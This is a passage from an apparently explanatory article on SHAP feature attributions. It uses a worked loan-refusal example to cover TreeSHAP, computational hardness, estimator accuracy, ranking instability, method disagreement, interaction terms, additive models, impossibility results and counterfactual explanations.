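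Pairing helps here too, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proved why. Shapley values depend only on the difference in expected score between each pattern and its complement, the pattern with every switch reversed. Ana's expected score is 35 if the lender knows only her income and 25 if it knows everything else, a difference of 10. In an additive explanation, this difference equals the income attribution minus the other two. Since all three sum to −25, the difference also equals twice the income attribution plus 25, so the income attribution is −7.5. One pair of patterns is enough because the loan model has no three-way interaction. In a model with such an interaction, different pairs give different answers, and the regression has to combine many of them.

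### TreeSHAP

The calculation can be much faster for a decision tree. Lundberg and colleagues start with a slow method that handles one set of known features at a time. It follows the tree from the top and takes the branch that matches the case whenever the tree checks a known feature. If the feature is unknown, it takes both branches and weights them by their shares of the training cases.

TreeSHAP sends all the sets of features down the tree together. At each check, the sets that contain the feature being checked follow the case's own branch, and the rest split between the two branches. The algorithm tracks only what proportion of the sets of each size reaches each branch, rather than listing the sets individually. It needs the sizes because the Shapley weights depend on them. At each leaf, it calculates how much of the leaf's value to attribute to each feature checked along the way.

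The slow method's running time is proportional to TL2ᴹ, where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and M the number of features. TreeSHAP replaces 2ᴹ with D², where D is the depth of the trees. With 100 features and a depth of 10, this reduces a factor of about 10³⁰ to 100. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues reported that TreeSHAP explained a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

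This version needs no background data. It was meant to compute conditional values, but it only partly does so. Suppose half the applicants have a high income, and 80% of those have a steady job, compared with 20% of the low-income applicants. Debt is still independent of both. The lender's formula is now a tree that checks income, then job, then debt.

If the lender knows only that Ana's income is low, the algorithm takes the low-income branch, where 20% of applicants have a steady job. The expected score is 32, the conditional value. If the lender knows only that she has no steady job, the algorithm reaches the income check first and weights both branches equally. The result is 35, the marginal value. The conditional value would be 32, because most applicants without a steady job also have a low income.

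Ana's attributions are then −10.5 for income and −7.5 for job, although the marginal and conditional value functions would both give −9 to each. If the tree checked job first, the two attributions would swap, even though every applicant's score would stay the same. The attributions from this version of TreeSHAP therefore depend on how the tree is arranged as well as on its predictions.

The interventional version, which requires background data, avoids the problem. It computes exact marginal values for the background rows supplied, but takes longer with more rows.

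### When exact values are out of reach

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) examines which models besides TreeSHAP's trees allow a fast exact calculation. It proved that if the features are independent, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average prediction. If you have the SHAP values, you can get the average by subtracting them all from the prediction. To get the SHAP values, you can calculate the average repeatedly with altered feature probabilities, which gives a set of equations whose solution contains the totals that the Shapley formula needs.

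| Distribution of the features | Model | Exact SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | linear regression, decision trees | polynomial time |
| Independent | logistic regression, neural networks with sigmoid units | #P-hard |
| Naive Bayes | linear regression, logistic regression, even trivial classifiers | NP-hard |
| The data table itself | decision trees | #P-hard |

Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a puzzle has a solution, for any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any such puzzle. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for either. Naive Bayes is a simple model of dependence in which the features all depend on one underlying variable and are otherwise independent.

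The last two rows concern conditional values. The last one means that no corrected version of TreeSHAP could compute exact conditional values from a data table in polynomial time, unless #P-hard problems can also be solved that fast. The table also shows that the choice of scale affects how hard SHAP values are to compute. A logistic regression's log-odds are linear in the features, so with independent features their SHAP values follow from a one-line formula. Its probabilities are not linear, and computing their exact SHAP values is #P-hard.

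These results describe the worst case as the number of features grows. A particular network may still be manageable, especially if many of its switch patterns behave alike.

### A better estimator and guaranteed bounds

Fumagalli and colleagues used their result about complements to build an estimator called OddSHAP. It represents the value function as a sum of terms, one for each group of features. Each term is a coefficient multiplied by +1 if an even number of the group's features are known, or by −1 if an odd number are. Swapping the known and unknown features changes a term's sign only if its group has an odd number of features. The terms for even-sized groups therefore cancel out of the differences between complements, and the estimator can ignore them.

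OddSHAP first samples pairs of complementary patterns and fits a set of decision trees to the results to find which odd-sized groups of features matter most. It then runs a regression on the single features and those groups and computes Shapley values from the fitted coefficients.

In tests on eight models with 14 to 101 features, the method's mean squared error with 10,000 patterns was 6 to 62 times lower than that of LeverageSHAP, an improved KernelSHAP from 2025. Since these are squared errors, the typical error in an attribution was about 2.4 to 8 times smaller.

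With fewer than ten patterns per feature, OddSHAP skips the regression and relies on the decision trees alone. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of patterns. Compared with OddSHAP, a competing method that assumes no interactions among five or more features had about six times lower squared error on a tree model for cancer data, but about 35 times higher squared error on a language model.

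For the tabular datasets, the researchers treated the SHAP values from interventional TreeSHAP with 50 background rows as correct. The test therefore measures how well OddSHAP recovers the values computed with those 50 rows, not whether another 50 would give the same explanation.

An estimate also doesn't come with a guaranteed margin of error. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) provides one for neural networks. Whatever else the lender knows, learning Ana's income changes her expected score by between −10 and −5, so her income attribution must lie in that range. Splitting the sets of other known facts by whether they include her job status gives two groups, each with half the total Shapley weight. The change is always −5 when her job status is included and −10 when it isn't, so this single split gives an attribution of exactly −7.5.

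Verified SHAP uses techniques from neural network verification to calculate the highest and lowest contribution a feature could make within a group of patterns, without running the network on each pattern. It then splits the groups where the range is still wide and repeats the calculation. The bounds are valid at every stage and eventually meet.

Boetius and colleagues tested Verified SHAP on networks for tabular data, with marginal values and 100 background rows. Running every pattern was faster than Verified SHAP for up to 2²⁰ patterns, but exhausted the processor's memory beyond that. Verified SHAP found exact values for up to 2²⁵ patterns, taking a median of 316 seconds in the largest case. For a dataset with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to find bounds within 10% of the network's output on either side.

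A 10% margin may be too wide to be useful with so many features. If 60 features shared the whole output equally, each would get less than 2% of it, so the bounds could fail to show whether an attribution is positive or negative. On three datasets with fewer than 60 features, the method did not reach even a 10% margin. For now, it may be most useful for checking estimators. It confirmed that LeverageSHAP is more accurate than KernelSHAP on networks too large for earlier tests.

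### Why two explanations of the same case differ

Even exact values can differ between two explanations of Ana's refusal.

| What changes | Effect on Ana's attributions | Does more computation remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The sampled orders or patterns | income gets −10 or −5 from a single order | yes |
| The sampled reference applicants | with 100 applicants, debt is typically within 1 point of −10 | yes, once the population is fixed |
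| The reference population | income gets −7.5 against all applicants and −20 against approved ones | no |
| The method | income gets −7.5 from SHAP and −20 from LIME with categorical features | no |
| The trained model | a model that uses postcode in place of income moves the −7.5 to postcode | no |

The attribution for debt varies with the reference sample because it equals −20 times the share of sampled applicants without high debt. In random samples of 100 applicants, that share typically varies by 5 percentage points, so the attribution varies by 1 point. In samples of 1,600, the attribution varies by a quarter of a point.

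Rankings can be less stable than the attributions they are based on. Ana's income and job have equal attributions in the full population, but in a random sample one of the two will usually be slightly more common, and its absence will appear to have counted against her more. A larger sample makes the gap smaller, but each is still about equally likely to rank first. A notice that listed only her top two reasons would give debt and either income or job, depending on the sample.

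### How often the top reasons change

Hwang and colleagues measured this kind of variation on four real datasets, two on credit (German Credit and Give Me Some Credit), one on diabetes and one on incomes in Virginia. They trained five kinds of model on each, from single decision trees to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables. They explained each held-out case five times, using 100 reference rows and a different random seed each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

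One measure was the overall distance between two sets of attributions. The explanations looked stable by this measure, because almost no pair in the main tests was further apart than a benchmark based on randomly generated attributions. They were much less stable when measured by whether the same three features had the largest attributions. The figures below are for KernelSHAP with FT-Transformer, the model whose top three features changed most often.

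| Dataset | Cases | Features | Pairs of runs with a different top three | Pairs with a different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| Virginia incomes | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

The last dataset is used to predict whether borrowers will have serious payment problems within two years. For more than two-thirds of them, the most important feature was not the same in all five runs. The researchers suggest that many attributions are small and close together, so slight changes can reorder them. High-confidence predictions also had unstable rankings.

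Most of this variation comes from the draw of reference rows. KernelSHAP used up to 1,024 patterns, which covers every pattern for ten or fewer features, so only German Credit, which has more, had error from sampling patterns. Raising the number of reference rows to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs with different top three features from 49% to 19% in Give Me Some Credit. Using all the training data reduced it to zero for diabetes. For German Credit, 9% to 13% of pairs still differed with all the training data, which suggests that sampling patterns caused the remaining variation.

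Replacing the reference data with 100 cluster centres stabilises the results with less computation, because the centres stay nearly the same from run to run. But it also changes what SHAP is estimating. For a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the explanations based on cluster centres had a different top three features from an explanation based on all the training data. The figure was 6% for ordinary random samples, even though their results are less repeatable, so repeatability alone is a misleading way to choose between the two methods.

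The paper opens with an applicant in German Credit to whom the model gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk. No two runs gave the same top three features, and the number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the range of each attribution and how often each feature reaches the top three, which would distinguish the two applicants.

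### Retrained models

Hwang and colleagues also kept the explanation settings fixed and retrained the models with different random seeds. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the reference rows did, while redrawing the rows had more effect on the two large ones.

Several models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, and Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe it in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. If postcode always matches income, a lender could train one model that uses income and another that uses postcode, and the two models could give each applicant the same score. Their marginal attributions would differ, and using more reference rows would only make the difference clearer. Each set of attributions would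 be correct for its own model, so an average of the two would describe neither model.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy pushed the prediction towards refusal in one explanation and away from it in another.

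Of the 25, 24 thought the sizes of the numbers couldn't be compared, because LIME returns regression coefficients and SHAP returns shares of a total. They compared the top features, their order and their signs instead. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four compare the top features of two explanations by counting how many they share, how many of those have the same rank, how many have the same sign, and how many have both. The other two compare how the two explanations order features that the user selects, such as salary and credit score.

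Feature agreement and rank agreement can differ widely for the same two explanations. Suppose one ranks the features debt, income, job and the other ranks them income, debt, job. Feature agreement is 1 because they share all three features, but rank agreement is ⅓ because only job has the same rank in both.

The researchers applied the measures to six methods, on four datasets and eight models. The methods included LIME, SHAP and techniques based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each input. The methods often disagreed with each other, across types of model and data.

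They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. Both groups were small, and the interviews covered only people who already used these tools. But the result is unsurprising, because LIME and SHAP measure different things and users can't learn from either output which one matters.

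*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that shows TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME explanations side by side for the same random forest, together with rules extracted from its trees. Users look for contradictions and check them against their own knowledge of the subject. Three specialists found the display useful for avoiding too much trust in a prediction. Users judge agreement by eye, so the paper doesn't measure how often the methods conflict.

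Disagreement between SHAP and LIME can reveal an interaction in the model. Without the bonus for having both a high income and a steady job, LIME with averaged-out features would give Ana the same attributions as SHAP, −5, −5 and −10, at any kernel width. If her LIME attributions change with the kernel width, the model must contain an interaction. Using only one of the two methods would hide this.

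*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes changing the model itself. Its training method lets developers limit how much the explanations disagree. The resulting model may be easier to explain, but agreement doesn't show that the explanations are right. For example, if two runs of permutation sampling each drew the same single order for Ana, they would both give −10 for income and both be off by 2.5 points.

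## What happens to interactions between features

The lender's formula gives 20 points to applicants who have both a high income and a steady job, but Ana's SHAP explanation doesn't show this bonus. It lists −7.5, −7.5 and −10, which add up to the correct total. To see how the bonus affected these numbers, we can split the value function into parts that belong to single features and parts that belong to groups of features.

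### Joint terms

Let m(S) be the part of the value function that appears only once the lender knows every feature in S:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(L)

L runs over all subsets of S, including the empty set and S itself. For a single feature, m is the change in the expected score when the lender learns only that feature. For a pair, it is v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅), the pair's total effect minus the two separate effects. Game theorists call m(S) the Harsanyi dividend. Adding up m over all subsets of S gives v(S), so the split works for any value function.

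These terms are the "blocks" in the argument for why only the Shapley division satisfies the axioms. The Shapley value adds up a feature's equal shares of them:

φᵢ = Σ m(S)/|S|, over all sets S that contain i.

For Ana, income and job each contribute 35 − 45 = −10 on their own. Their joint term is 30 − 35 − 35 + 45 = +5, and each gets half of it, so both attributions are −10 + 2.5 = −7.5. Debt has no joint terms, so its attribution stays at −10.

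The joint term depends on the reference population. It is +5 when the reference is all applicants, because few of them have the 20-point bonus, and +20 when the reference is only approved applicants, who all have it.

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) proves that value functions and decompositions of this kind correspond one to one. Choosing how to treat unknown features therefore also determines what counts as an interaction. In the earlier case where postcode always matches income, the conditional value function gives the two a joint term of +10, even though the formula doesn't use the postcode.

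### An attribution of zero

Suppose the lender replaces the 20-point bonus with a 40-point deduction for having both a high income and a steady job. Consider an applicant with a high income and no steady job. If the lender learns only about the income, the expected score falls by 5, because half of high-income applicants have a steady job and lose the 40 points. If the lender already knows that the applicant has no steady job, the deduction cannot apply, and the high income raises the expected score by 5. The average of these two changes is 0.

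In the formula, income contributes −5 alone and gets half of a joint term of +10, for a total of 0. The applicant would reasonably conclude that income played no part, but their score would be 10 points lower with a low income.

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) shows that an attribution of zero can also hide discrimination. Its invented admissions model gives each applicant a score of g + d − 2dg and admits those who score above 0. Here g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department. A woman who applies to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there scores 2 and is admitted. If both features average zero, the woman's attributions for gender and department are both 0.

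They found a similar case in a decision tree that predicts from the light level and the hour whether anyone is in an office. The average prediction is 24%. For one reading, learning the light level alone raises it to 40%. Once the hour is known, learning the same light level lowers the prediction from 25% to 1%. The attribution for light is the average of +16 and −24, or −4 percentage points. (The paper's text gives the final prediction as 25%, but the steps in its diagram add up only with 1%.)

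### What an exact sum shows

The attributions in all these examples sum exactly to the prediction minus the baseline. Sarpong and Commey point out that this property is a theorem about the method, not a finding about a particular model or dataset. The exact sum doesn't show that each feature has an effect of its own.

Kumar and colleagues compare the models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃, with independent features that average zero. For the input (1, 1, 1), both models return 3, and SHAP gives every feature 1. The attributions don't show that increasing x₂ has twice the effect in the second model. If a function consisted entirely of one interaction among eight features, SHAP would give each feature an eighth of it, and the sum would still be exact.

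In LIME, a low R² can be a sign that a sum of separate pushes describes the model poorly. SHAP's sum gives no such sign, because it is exact whether the model is additive or made only of interactions.

### Shapley residuals

Kumar and colleagues propose a measure of what the attributions leave out. The eight sets of facts the lender might know about Ana can be treated as the corners of a cube. Each edge connects two sets that differ by one fact, and its value is the change in the expected score when the lender learns that fact. A feature with no interactions has the same change on all four of its edges. For debt, the change is always −10, but for income it is −10 on two edges and −5 on the other two.

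The method then finds a function on the corners whose changes along the edges best fit, by least squares, these four values on the income edges and 0 on all the others. This function's total change from the empty set to the full set is −7.5, the Shapley value. The errors left by the fit form the Shapley residual. For Ana's income, the error has a magnitude of 1.25 points on each of the eight edges that add income or job, and is zero on the debt edges. For debt, the residual is zero on every edge.

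Adding the residuals of several features shows whether they interact with any features outside their group. Ana's income and job residuals cancel because the two features interact only with each other.

With the conditional value function, a residual can come from the data instead of the model. For example, the linear model x₁ + 3x₂ contains no interaction. If its features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation α, the attributions for the input (1, 1) are 1 + α and 3 − α, and both residuals have size 2α.

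Calculating residuals exactly requires the value of every set of features, which limits the method to about 20 or 30 features. Kumar and colleagues also left open whether people can use residuals to make better decisions about a model.

### Reporting joint terms

A residual warns that an attribution hides something, but other methods put the interaction itself into the explanation. For a pair of features, the Shapley interaction index averages

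v(A ∪ {i, j}) − v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A ∪ {j}) + v(A)

over the sets A of other known features, using weights like those in the Shapley formula. Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, call a positive index a complementary effect and a negative one a redundant effect. Ana's index for income and job is +5, but "complementary" is a misleading label for it. Her low income and missing job each cost her the same chance of a bonus, so their effects overlap. The labels make more sense when the contributions are gains.

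We can't simply list this index beside the Shapley values, because those already include the joint term. Ana's total would be −7.5 − 7.5 − 10 + 5 = −20 instead of −25. *Faith-Shap* (2022) calls this loss of exact summation a critical caveat, and three later methods avoid it:

- Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values report terms for groups of up to n features. With n = 2, they subtract half of each pair's index from both members.
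- Shapley-Taylor indices, from *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019), also set a maximum group size. As *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) sets out, they measure smaller groups starting from no known features, and average only the terms for the largest groups over the orders.
- Faith-Shap fits all the terms up to the chosen size to the value function at once, much as KernelSHAP does with single features.

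When the largest groups allowed are pairs, all three give Ana −10 for each feature and +5 for income and job together. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that the three always agree when the explanation allows groups as large as the model's largest interaction, provided that we use the marginal value function or the features are independent.

They can disagree if the model has larger interactions, as in the earlier example of a model that returns 1 only if three features are all present. Its only non-zero term is the joint term for those three.

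| Method | Each feature | Each pair | All three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | ⅓ | – | – | 1 |
| Shapley values plus interaction index for pairs | ⅓ | ½ | – | 2½ |
| n-Shapley values, n = 2 | −⅙ | ½ | – | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | −⅙ | ½ | – | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 0 | ⅓ | – | 1 |
| n-Shapley values, n = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

None of the explanations that leave out interactions among three or more features describes the model correctly. Two of them give each feature a negative attribution, although no feature ever lowers the output.

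An explanation gets longer as it includes larger groups of features. Pelegrina and colleagues note that M features require M(M + 1)/2 numbers for single features and pairs. That is 6 for Ana's three features, 55 for ten features and 465 for thirty. A complete account needs a term for every set of features. Bordt and von Luxburg keep their charts to one bar per feature by splitting each interaction term equally among the features involved. The bars show how much comes from interactions of each size, but not which features interact.

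Interactions among many features are hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested checkerboard functions, whose output depends on several features jointly and on none alone. With enough samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-way interaction, but measuring it precisely would have taken an impractical number of samples. Too few samples also produced spurious effects for smaller groups of features.

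### Models that are additive from the start

A developer can instead avoid hidden interactions by leaving them out of the model. A generalized additive model (GAM) has the form

prediction = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_M(x_M)

where β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve that depends on one feature. A classifier usually predicts log-odds this way. The curves can bend, so a GAM can, for example, treat the first 1,000 of income differently from the next. Points scores such as that of the German credit bureau SCHUFA also add up separate contributions. Some GAMs include terms for selected pairs of features, and the lender's formula is a small example. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used GAM, learns its curves and pair terms from decision trees.

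For a GAM without pair terms, marginal SHAP values reproduce the model's curves, each shifted so that its average is zero. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that this holds however strongly the features are correlated, whereas the same result for conditional SHAP values requires independent features. When they ran KernelSHAP on a GAM trained on census data about travel, the attributions for one feature lay almost exactly on its curve.

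SHAP therefore adds little to such a model, since the reader can look up each contribution directly. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that this avoids the reliability problems of explanations computed afterwards, because the numbers shown are the ones the model adds up. Koike's model uses only pair terms, each shaped like a smooth hill or valley. For one Titanic passenger, the predicted log-odds of survival are −0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097, or about −1.92, which is a probability of 13%. The −2.012 belongs to age and ticket class together, and the model doesn't need to divide it between them.

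*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, such as linear regression or decision trees, and moving gradually to more complex ones, with GAMs as a step in between. A lender who followed this advice would use a complex model only if it predicted noticeably better.

### The cost in accuracy

In 2022, Bordt and von Luxburg compared GAMs without interactions with three more complex types of model on four datasets. The GAMs did fairly well, but on the harder datasets some other model was usually slightly more accurate. Relying more on interactions did not always help, since a nearest-neighbour classifier relied heavily on them and tended to be less accurate than the GAM.

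Koike's 2026 comparison on six datasets shows how much the cost varies. The table gives three of them, with XGBoost at its default settings.

| Dataset and measure | EBM without pairs | EBM with pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals, error (lower is better) | 99.8 | 49.4 | 40.6 |
| California house prices, error (lower is better) | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Adult income, AUC (higher is better) | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.928 |

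The error is the root mean square error. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Leaving out interactions does not measurably worsen results on the income data but more than doubles the error for bike rentals. Adding pair terms reverses most of that increase, and for house prices it makes the EBM as accurate as XGBoost. These results agree with *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), which describes GAMs as competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but weaker where interactions among many features dominate.

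XGBoost is no longer the strongest competitor. On the *TabAbax* (2026) leaderboard, which covered 41 methods and 142 datasets as of October 2026, the top places go to tabular foundation models, neural networks trained in advance on many tables. The leader, Kumo-Tabular, is about 316 Elo points ahead of a tuned XGBoost ensemble. *TabArena* (2025) equates a 400-point lead in its own ratings with odds of 10 to 1. If the same conversion applies here, Kumo-Tabular would win about 86% of direct comparisons with the ensemble. On average, it trails the best method on each dataset by 7.8%, compared with 19% for the ensemble.

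The only additive models on the leaderboard are linear ones, which rank near the bottom. The leaderboard includes no EBM or other GAM with curves, so knowing that an EBM matches XGBoost wouldn't help a lender much in estimating how much accuracy it would give up relative to the newest models. The lender would have to test an EBM and the newest models on its own data.

### Reading an additive model

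An additive model shows what it adds for each feature, but the curves can still mislead when features are correlated. Suppose postcode again matches income for every applicant. The lender could then replace the term 10·income with 30·income − 20·postcode, and every applicant would get the same score as before. Both versions are transparent, but the second appears to penalise wealthy postcodes. Statisticians call the general problem concurvity. The curves of some features can approximate the curve of another, so the data don't determine which feature should get the credit. Koike leaves this problem for future work.

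Real GAMs also differ in this way. In 2020, *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* found that different training algorithms gave different insights into the same data. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that GAMs with similar accuracy can show significantly different patterns.

Pair terms add another ambiguity, even when the features are independent. The lender's formula directly gives Ana terms of 0 for income, 0 for job and −20 for debt, starting from 40. Measuring each term from its average instead gives her −10 for each feature and +5 for income and job together, starting from 45. Both sets of terms describe the same model and the same score, so the lender has to say which convention it uses.

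Some curves are also too irregular to interpret, as Koike found with the EBM's curves for age and fare in the Titanic data. His smoother pair terms are meant to solve this, but they sometimes reduce accuracy. His model's error for bike rentals was 66.0, compared with 49.4 for the EBM with pairs. *FlagGAM* (2026), which builds an additive model from simple rules, warns that learned rules may reflect bias, measurement errors or how the data were sampled, and that they shouldn't be treated as causal thresholds without being checked against knowledge of the subject.

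## Why an attribution does not say what would change the decision

Ana's attributions show how far each fact about her moved her score from the average applicant's. After being refused the loan, she may also want to know how her score would respond if one of those facts changed, and which changes would get her the loan. All three answers depend on the same formula, but one can be a poor guide to the others.

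### Ana's route to approval

With only three features, we can run the formula on every change Ana might make.

| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | refused |
| high income | 30 | refused |
| steady job | 30 | refused |
| debt cleared | 40 | refused |
| debt cleared, high income | 50 | refused |
| debt cleared, steady job | 50 | refused |
| high income, steady job | 60 | approved |
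| all three | 80 | approved |

Debt has the largest attribution, −10, and clearing it raises her score more than any other single change. But that only takes her to 40, and one further change only takes her to 50. A high income and a steady job together take her to 60, which is enough even if she keeps the debt. If she worked down the list of attributions from the largest, she would have to change all three facts instead of two.

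Testing one change at a time doesn't find this route either. A high income and a steady job together add 40 points because of the bonus, but each adds only 10 alone, so they look like the least promising changes when tested separately.

With approved applicants as the reference population, income and job get −20 each and debt gets −10, so the ranking matches the remedy. But Ana can't tell from the list that she can leave her debt alone. The match also depends on who the approved applicants are. If none of them had high debt, all three facts would get −20, even though the formula and Ana's shortest route to approval would be the same.

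### A limit on what attributions can reveal

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this kind of problem extends beyond small examples. The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete (locally accurate) and linear (additive), as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. It also assumes that the range of possible models includes some that behave alike in one place and differently elsewhere, which is easily true of neural networks.

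Suppose a user has only the attributions and wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. The sensitivity of a rule for reading the attributions is how often it answers "raise" when the score would rise, and its specificity is how often it answers "lower" when the score would fall. Someone who ignored the attributions and answered "raise" at random 70% of the time would have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%. The two rates add up to 100% for any random guesser. According to the theorem, no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a higher total across all possible models.

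Models with one relevant feature show the idea of the proof. Suppose incomes in the reference population are spread evenly between 0 and 100,000, and models A and B both give a score of 20 to an applicant who earns 20,000. Near that income, each extra 1,000 adds a point in model A and subtracts a point in model B. SHAP's attribution for income is the applicant's score minus the average score. Only 2% of the population earns between 19,000 and 21,000, so we can keep each model's slope in that range and choose its other scores to make the average 27.5. Income then gets an attribution of −7.5 in both models.

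A user who sees −7.5 cannot tell the models apart, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same problem arises with any other value, because we could raise or lower the curves far from 20,000 to give both models any attribution, positive or negative, without changing their outputs near the applicant. The attribution depends on the model's outputs for the whole population, while the user's question is about a small part of it.

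This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that SHAP gives the wrong impression half the time in practice. If the user knows that the model is linear, a negative attribution for a below-average income shows that a higher income would help. The theorem covers SHAP with the marginal value function and continuous features, but not LIME, conditional SHAP values or the lender's formula, whose features are all 0 or 1. SHAP satisfies the theorem's two conditions, and the theorem is about what users can't learn from methods that satisfy them. Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions, is therefore inaccurate.

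Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define the task they want an explanation for. Running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for that task can work better than a complex attribution method. To find out whether a slightly higher income would help, a lender can raise the income a little and run the model again. For ten yes-or-no features, checking every change to one or two of them takes 55 runs, compared with the 102,400 needed for exact SHAP values with 100 reference applicants. The lender can't try every value of a continuous feature, so it would have to sample and might miss a change that works.

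### Attributions and logical relevance

Since 2023, Joao Marques-Silva and others have criticised SHAP for giving weight to logically irrelevant features. A feature is logically irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of facts that guarantees the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) presents the latest version of the argument and includes a model with two features, A and B, each 0 or 1. The model returns 1 whenever A is 1. When A is 0, it returns 1.5 if B is 1 and −0.5 if B is 0.

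When both features are 1, the output is 1, and it stays 1 whatever the value of B, so A is relevant and B is not. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Learning that A is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 if B is unknown, but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if B is already known to be 1. These changes cancel, so SHAP gives A an attribution of 0 and gives B the whole 0.25 difference between the output and the average.

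The researchers also built examples with continuous features and smoothly changing outputs, to answer the objection that the problem affects only models with a few discrete values. They conclude that the most significant findings in publications that rely on SHAP should be reassessed.

Their remedy keeps the Shapley formula and replaces the value function. The new one is

v(S) = 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

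In the two-feature example, A now gets 1 and B gets 0. Ana's low income alone guarantees her refusal, and so does her lack of a steady job, so income and job get ½ each and debt gets 0. If the prediction is a number, somebody has to decide how far it may move before it counts as different. If we explain Ana's score and treat any score within 10 points of it as the same, debt gets ⅔ and income and job get ⅙ each.

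The team's software, nuSHAP, estimates these values. For each prediction, the researchers compared nuSHAP's ranking of the most important features with SHAP's, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The average score for each of ten tabular datasets was between 0.05 and 0.84, and the average for images of handwritten digits was zero. This shows that the two methods often measure different things, but not which one a given user needs. For complex models, nuSHAP checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs. If that sample is the training data and only one person in it has a particular income, that income alone will appear to guarantee the person's prediction.

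Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading when it doesn't match their definition of logical relevance, and their examples prove that SHAP scores can be misleading in this sense. Defenders of SHAP can reply that nobody designed it to measure logical relevance, and that 0 and 0.25 are the correct average changes in the two-feature example. But a reader could easily take A's score of 0 to mean that A didn't matter, although it was the only feature that could have changed the output.

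Ana can't work out what to change from the new value function either. Another lender might approve anyone with a high income or a steady job. It would refuse Ana because she has neither, and the new function would again give her income and her job status ½ each. She would need to change only one of them to be approved there, but both to be approved by her own lender.

The sets of facts behind the scores are more useful to Ana than the scores themselves. As the paper explains, a change can reverse a decision only if it alters at least one fact in every minimal set that guarantees the decision. Ana's low income guarantees the refusal by itself, and so does her lack of a steady job, so she has to change both.

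### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation answers Ana's question directly by describing a similar case that gets a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. The explanation gives the changed values and the new outcome, assuming everything else stays the same, and doesn't describe how the model works inside.

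To find such a case, they search for an input x′ that minimises

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the original case, y′ is the desired output, and d is the distance between the original and changed cases. The search increases λ, the penalty for missing y′, until the output is close enough to it. The suggested distance is the sum of the changes to all the features, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. This distance tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

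In the lender's population, all three features vary equally, so the distance depends only on the number of changes. The nearest approved case to Ana has a high income, a steady job and the same high debt. SHAP gives debt 0 when that case is its single reference, but finding the case already shows what would change the decision. The suggested distance also fails easily for yes-or-no features. If fewer than half the applicants had high debt, the median absolute deviation of debt would be zero, and the lender would need another way to scale that feature.

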